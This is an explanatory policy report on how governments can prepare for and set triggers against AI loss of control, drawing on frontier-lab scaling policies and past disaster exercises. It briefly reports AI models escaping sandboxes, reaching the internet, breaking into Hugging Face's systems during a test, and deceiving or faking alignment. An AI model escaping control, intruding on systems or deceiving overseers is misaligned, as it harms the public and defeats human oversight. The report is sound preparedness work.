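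The threshold includes the number of attempts because a model that escapes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of escaping at least once in 20 attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. The second team is there because Claude models reached the open internet by mistake during the 2026 tests.

The last row does the most to prevent delay. Since the checks begin unless someone stops them, an official who wants to wait has to say so and give a reason. The 90-day limit reduces the harm from a false alarm, because the government must justify continuing the checks after that.

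### If-then commitments

AI companies make promises of this kind about their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it never to arrive can both agree to this, since the second group thinks the promise will require little beyond testing.

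His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer would have to act if the model gave such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. It could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get that help, and it would have to store the model securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

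The ideal test would compare how often novices manage to build a weapon with and without the model, but nobody can run it safely. Testers can set harmless laboratory tasks that are difficult in similar ways, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests are simpler, such as questions about biology. If a model does badly on them even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't replace an expert. A model that does well may or may not be dangerous, so Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the threshold.

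He didn't think the method suited every risk, because when harm builds up through many small incidents, there may be no clear moment to act. He also expected voluntary promises to fail eventually under commercial pressure, and hoped that regulators would turn the ones that worked into rules.

### How OpenAI's highest threshold worked in August 2026

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. The company doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, it also requires protections during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay about that version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified what those protections would be, so it had decided only part of its response to that threshold in advance.

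On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI treated its doubt as sufficient reason to act, so it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

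OpenAI was convinced by 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold changed what OpenAI did, and the company acted before it was certain. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it, chose the response and decided that the response was good enough. Less than four weeks passed between the first announcement and the release. The published examples come mostly from browsers and an operating system, so an outsider could dispute whether they amount to "many" critical systems.

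OpenAI attributes the most drastic step, a two-week pause in some of its training, to a different, earlier incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a much more precise trigger. If automated monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule has nearly all the parts of a usable trigger, and it makes pausing the default when the teams are uncertain. It would be stronger if it named one person to decide when they disagree. The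 monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### Why Anthropic kept rewriting its thresholds

Anthropic published its first if-then policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed staff to build better protections against chemical and biological misuse, which the company switched on in May 2025. But the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

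Anthropic adopted the protections anyway, as a precaution. The uncertain evidence was a bigger problem outside the company, because it left Anthropic with a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act too.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic added one in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its normal pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by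 81.

The July revision clarified how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI assistance doubles it again, so progress continues at its old rate with AI responsible for half of it. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the pace might stay constant instead of accelerating. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could take over much of the research without setting off the trigger.

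The people who set a threshold can also move it because they change their minds about the danger. In 2023 Anthropic had a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive independently. In 2024 it decided that the abilities it had described did not require stricter protections, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. That decision may have been right. Whoever sets a threshold should write down at the time why it matters, so that others can later judge whether the reason has gone away or people have just got used to the ability.

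*Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that people have got used to AI behavior that might once have alarmed them. It suggests that someone writing commitments in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI deceived people or pretended to be aligned, and models have since done such things or come close. The argument depends on these imagined thresholds being well placed, which is more plausible for some than for others.

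### Competitive pressure

A company that stops at a threshold may lose customers to one that doesn't. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework allowed the company to consider releasing a very risky model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than its rival and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

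Anthropic went further in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy committed it to pause development when its protections were inadequate. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safety measures and its own are worse.

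Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thinks it more honest to say so now than to break them quietly later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence published on the day of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises. Even so, a government that had counted on the old pause as a safeguard now has to remove it from its plan.

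Rules that bind every developer would weaken the excuse that rivals won't stop. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Until such rules exist, the minister should treat a company's threshold as information about its intentions and set her own triggers for anything the public depends on.

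### RAND's two triggers and the latest measurements

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, gives two examples of triggers for governments: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, plans that assume AGI will arrive late would need revising.

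AI may be close to the software trigger. In February 2026, AI could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The critical essay on OpenAI's threshold puts the doubling time for task length at about 3.5 months. Reaching tasks of two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take 2.7 doublings, so AI would get there around the end of 2026 if that trend continues. RAND does not specify a success rate, and the date would be later if the trigger required AI to succeed four times out of five.

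The research trigger is harder to judge. RAND's reviewers describe the situation in early 2026 in words rather than as a percentage. They say AI tools reportedly made programming and AI research much more productive, while people still chose the direction of the research and came up with the new hypotheses. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's own threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A percentage could also mislead, because AI agents that completed half of the short tasks researchers chose to hand over would not necessarily be doing half the research. Anyone using the trigger would first have to decide whether to count tasks, hours of work or the value of the results.

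OpenAI's own Critical threshold for self-improvement has similar problems. One way to cross it is for AI to produce a new generation of models five times as fast as in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, AI would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before crossing the threshold. The critical essay adds that estimates of even the best-measured trend, improvement in training methods, range from a doubling every 4.5 months to one every 14.3 months, which is wide enough to hide a considerable acceleration.

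The essay proposes halting development when AI can complete two-month tasks with a 50% success rate, as measured by an independent body. That is far easier to check, but "two months" still needs a definition. It could mean about 330 working hours or 1,440 elapsed hours, and at the current doubling rate AI would reach 1,440 hours about seven months after reaching 330.

RAND's reviewers warn against automatic "trip wires". They note that AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They prefer to use indicators for regular reassessment, because people dispute what a threshold means once it is reached and the right response depends on circumstances. This caution makes sense for drastic measures such as a national shutdown, which could cost billions if triggered wrongly. An unnecessary meeting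 would take only an afternoon, so the minister can make small, reversible steps of that kind automatic. The same signal can also start a short deadline for deciding on larger steps.

### What the law requires companies to report

American authorities now receive some information by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

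The difference between the deadlines could matter a great deal if a model escaped. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become eight in 72 hours and more than 32,000 in 15 days. Reports under both laws go to state officials, so a minister in another country would need her own reporting rule or an agreement to share the reports.

California counts loss of control among the incidents that developers must report, but Stix and colleagues found no common definition of the term. They warn that without one, people could miss early signs or raise false alarms over minor faults. A government can avoid some of the confusion by naming a specific event, such as a copy of a model running on a computer that the developer does not control.

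An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, so it can trigger an emergency response but comes too late to trigger the years of preparation that the response requires. For earlier warning, the minister would need the results of tests run before a model is released, and the right to have her own experts check them.

### When the signal comes too late

Suppose the emergency shutdown takes 18 months to build, and the best available signal comes six months before the danger. The work must start a year before the signal. More generally, if building takes *B* months, officials take *D* months to decide and the signal gives *W* months' warning, the work has to start

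*B* + *D* − *W*

months before the signal. If the minister needs three months to approve the budget, the answer rises from 12 months to 15.

Nobody knows when the signal will come, so she can't schedule a start 12 months before it, but she could look for an earlier signal. If the current signal is AI completing tasks that take a person 160 hours, and that length doubles every 3.5 months, then the signal a year earlier would be tasks of about 15 hours. AI had reached 12 hours in February 2026, so on that trend it passed 15 hours in the spring.

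Alternatively, the minister can divide the work. Drafting the law and negotiating with the rental firms might take 12 months and cost $10 million, while installing the equipment and training staff might take the other six months and cost $90 million. She can pay for the first part now and wait for the signal before paying for the rest. If the signal never comes, she will have spent a tenth of the budget unnecessarily. RAND's reviewers recommend a similar division for job losses: a government can wait for evidence of unemployment before paying extra benefits, but it should start building the payment system earlier because that takes years.

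Her plan still depends on the estimate of six months' warning. If she gets only three, the shutdown will be ready three months late, so she should also ask which remaining work she could cheaply do early, such as training the staff.

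## Checking whether preparation has improved

By this stage the minister has a plan for an escaped model, triggers for the expensive measures and a report from at least one exercise, but she could still be no better able to deal with an escape. Governments rehearsed similar disasters before Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19 and wrote down the weaknesses they found, but still had many of those weaknesses when the real disasters came.

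### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In July 2004, more than 300 officials in Louisiana spent a week working through the effects of Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. In the scenario, 67,000 people died and at least 200,000 needed evacuation after the storm. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans 13 months later. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

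*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the committee's full report, explains why the rehearsal achieved so little. Louisiana first asked for federal money in 2000 but did not get enough to start until 2004. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then judged the proposal too costly, so state officials dropped six of its 14 topics. One was evacuation before landfall, which they thought other plans covered. But a federal study had found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport.

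Exercises usually test an existing plan, but the organisers had so little time that they used this one to write the plan, producing a 120-page draft. They postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. When officials discussed transport in July 2005, they judged the planning for buses and people to be less than 10% complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and no level of government solved the problem before Katrina.

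The exercise still did some good. During Katrina, rescue crews used a method from the draft plan to carry thousands of people to dry ground, where other teams were supposed to collect them for medical checks. But many waited there for days without food or water because nobody had arranged the vehicles. In the committee's hearing, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a local emergency director, Jesse St. Amant, called Pam a success because its lessons had helped his colleagues evacuate people. He may be right that more people would have died without it. The scenario's death toll was far too high for Katrina, which passed about 15 miles east of the city, but the warning about transport was accurate.

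A minister can avoid one of these failures by giving whoever runs her exercises a small reserve to spend without further approval, so that a travel bill doesn't hold up months of work.

### Crimson Contagion and the lack of time

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion with 12 states, 87 hospitals and 19 federal departments and agencies. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China reached Chicago and was expected to kill 586,000 Americans. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) says that HHS had to lead the response but could not direct other departments or pay for their help. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion immediately. The country could not make enough masks or other protective equipment, and states did not know how to request federal supplies.

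HHS issued the report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. Officials at HHS and FEMA said they had no time to act on the findings before the pandemic, according to *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. States soon struggled to get protective equipment, and in March FEMA took over leadership of the federal response from HHS. The country eventually recorded more than a million Covid-19 deaths.

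Officials could not have built mask factories in five months, but they had known about some of these problems for a decade. GAO counted 74 exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. It examined 19 after-action reports from exercises and real outbreaks and found 155 areas for improvement that concerned several agencies. Of these, 54 were about coordinating the response and its resources, and 52 were about managing information. Officials told GAO that the departments had no shared mechanism for making sure agencies corrected such faults.

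For 28 of the exercises, GAO could see which capabilities the organisers had set out to test, and none included supply chain security. GAO did not select its 19 reports at random or check whether agencies had corrected each fault, so its count shows which problems recurred but not how many went unsolved. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security said preparedness had improved steadily since 2009.

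### Exercise Cygnus and a board that stopped meeting

Britain had more than three years between a pandemic exercise and COVID-19 to improve its preparation. Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016 with more than 950 participants, simulated an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

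Hallett reports that in February 2017 a committee of ministers then agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for different kinds of pandemic and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion. Officials then created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan left out all three ideas. The board's deadline slipped by a year, and it did not meet for a year from November 2018. The ministers' committee never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

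A smaller exercise in February 2016, called Alice, came closer to the real crisis because it simulated an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. Participants agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing paper on South Korea's recent MERS outbreak. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the paper. The association that represents local councils did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

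South Korea did act on its experience of MERS. It added hospital beds for isolating patients and built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. These measures helped it find and isolate people with Covid-19 in early 2020. But South Korea was responding to a real outbreak, and deaths give politicians a stronger reason to spend money than a simulation does.

Like any collection of disasters, these cases leave out the successes, so they can't show how often exercises are wasted.

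### Research on whether scenario planning improves results

Even if a government acts on the findings of its scenario work, it needs some reason to think that the work leads to better decisions. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), the management researchers Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning improved the quality of people's decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. An official with this bias might approve a safeguard that "stops 90% of attacks" but reject one that "lets 10% through".

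This is better evidence than a company's story about its own success, because the researchers controlled who used the method. But such an experiment can only measure decisions soon after people make them. It can't show whether a ministry would still think more clearly two years later, when it has a budget to defend, or whether its decisions would turn out well.

*Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), by René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum, compares companies' preparation in 2008 with their performance in 2015. The researchers assessed how much each company needed to watch for changes in its surroundings and how well developed its methods for doing so were. Companies whose methods matched their needs had 33% higher profitability and 200% higher growth in market value than the average.

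The seven-year gap means that high profits in 2015 cannot have paid for the foresight work in 2008, but it does not rule out that well-run companies do more foresight work and would have earned more anyway. Suppose half of all companies are well run and earn a 15% return, while the others earn 5%, so the average is 10%. If 80% of the well-run companies and 20% of the others do foresight work, and the work has no effect, the companies that do it will still earn 13% on average. That is 30% above the overall average, close to the 33% in the study. The sample was also small, at fewer than 100 companies, and profit is a poor measure of readiness for a rare catastrophe.

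A government could get better evidence by introducing its exercises gradually. If 20 regional offices need training, the minister's staff could train ten chosen at random, then give all 20 the same surprise drill before training the rest. Because the order was random, a large difference in results would probably come from the training rather than better management. With only 20 offices, the staff could still miss a modest effect.

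### Why a high ranking can mislead

Hallett notes that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The first Global Health Security Index, published that October, appeared to confirm this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, and gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. In February 2020 President Donald Trump cited the American ranking at a press conference about the new virus.

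Both countries later had some of the highest death rates in the rich world. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, and Vietnam, which ranked 50th, had very few deaths in 2020. The index relied on public information about things such as laws, plans and laboratories, so it could record that a country had a plan but not whether its leaders would use it in time. An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. The United States was near the bottom of the index for access to health care, which matters when sick people decide whether to get tested.

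The index's defenders reply that it was never meant to predict deaths. The average score was only 40.2, and the index was published with a warning that no country was fully prepared. They also point out that raw death counts are misleading, because some countries fail to record many deaths and some have much older populations. Suppose a disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. If infection is equally common at all ages, the disease will kill about 1.1% of those infected in a country where 20% of people are over 65, and about 0.35% in a country where 5% are. The older country's death rate would be about three times as high even if both had prepared equally well.

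Researchers who adjusted for such differences have reached conflicting conclusions. In 2022 a large study in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between countries' index scores and their infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality after adjustment, though the United States remained an outlier. Several of the 2023 researchers had worked on the index and had an interest in defending it, but their adjustments address a real weakness in the early comparisons.

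A ranking is therefore more useful as a list of gaps to investigate than as a measure of safety. The same would be true of a ranking for AI preparedness. A government could earn points for having an AI security institute and an incident-reporting law even if the institute had nobody to answer calls at night.

### Outside checks

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* would make it harder for a government to forget what it has learned. As well as replacing single worst-case scenarios, the Inquiry wants the UK's governments to:

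- hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering everything from the first outbreak to several waves of infection;
- publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and within six months a plan stating who will do what;
- tell their legislatures at least every three years which recommendations they have accepted or rejected, and what progress they have made;
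- bring in red teams from outside government to challenge plans and advice;
- create an independent body by law to assess preparedness across the country.

Under these rules, officials would have had to publish an action plan for Exercise Alice by the end of August 2016, and anyone could have seen that it was missing. But the Inquiry allows governments to withhold reports for national security reasons, and officials could claim that exemption for almost any exercise about AI. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general findings and give the secret ones to a parliamentary committee with the right to ask about progress.

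Three years between exercises is also too long for AI. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in that time. An annual exercise would be safer, with smaller drills in between. Hallett accepts that exercises are expensive and distract ministers from more urgent work, so the annual one may have to be short.

The UK also assesses its ability to respond to emergencies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the country's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of its response capabilities, and a red team challenged the assessment for the first time. This kind of assessment records what the government can already do, which their own matrix leaves out.

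The assessment is a limited test of readiness for AI. Even with a red team, the government is judging itself, and a capability that works well in a flood may be little use against a runaway model. Mengesha and colleagues say that Britain's risk register and national risk assessment treat AI as a long-term influence on other dangers rather than as a possible emergency in itself. They argue that governments could adapt such assessments to AI without many new processes, mainly by adding a broad set of AI scenarios. The minister could start by asking whether any of the 23 capabilities would help her cut off a model running on rented computers.

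### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who did not write the plan can check an AI preparedness programme in a few days by asking for evidence of specific changes. The examples in the table refer to the minister's emergency team.

| What to check | Convincing evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Findings have named owners and dates | One official has to agree an emergency contact with every large computer rental firm by 1 March. | "The department will consider the findings." |
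| The budget moved | The accounts show money for night staff that was not there before the exercise. | The team has new duties but the same funds. |
| New players have retested the plan | Officials who missed the first exercise coped with a changed scenario. | The same people repeated the same scenario faster. |
| Real incidents have changed the scenarios | After Claude models reached the internet by mistake in 2026, planners added a case in which testers wrongly believe a model is offline. | The scenarios are older than the AI models in use. |
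| Someone has recorded what was rejected and why | A signed note explains why the minister refused a national shutdown power and what would reopen the question. | A proposal disappears between two drafts. |
| The people who must act have seen the findings | The rental firms can describe their part in the plan. | The report never left the ministry. |

The reviewer should pick the most serious findings and follow each one from the exercise report to the budget, the new procedure and the latest test, rather than simply count completed actions. If the department has finished 45 of 50 actions, it can report 90% progress even though the remaining five include the shutdown order.

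A surprise test is useful because nobody can prepare the paperwork for it. Suppose that before the reforms, the reviewer's staff phoned the emergency team at ten random times and reached someone with authority to act within an hour three times. After the reforms, they succeeded in eight of ten calls. If nothing had changed, an improvement at least that large would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The calls would show that one known weakness had probably become smaller, though not that the team could stop a runaway model.
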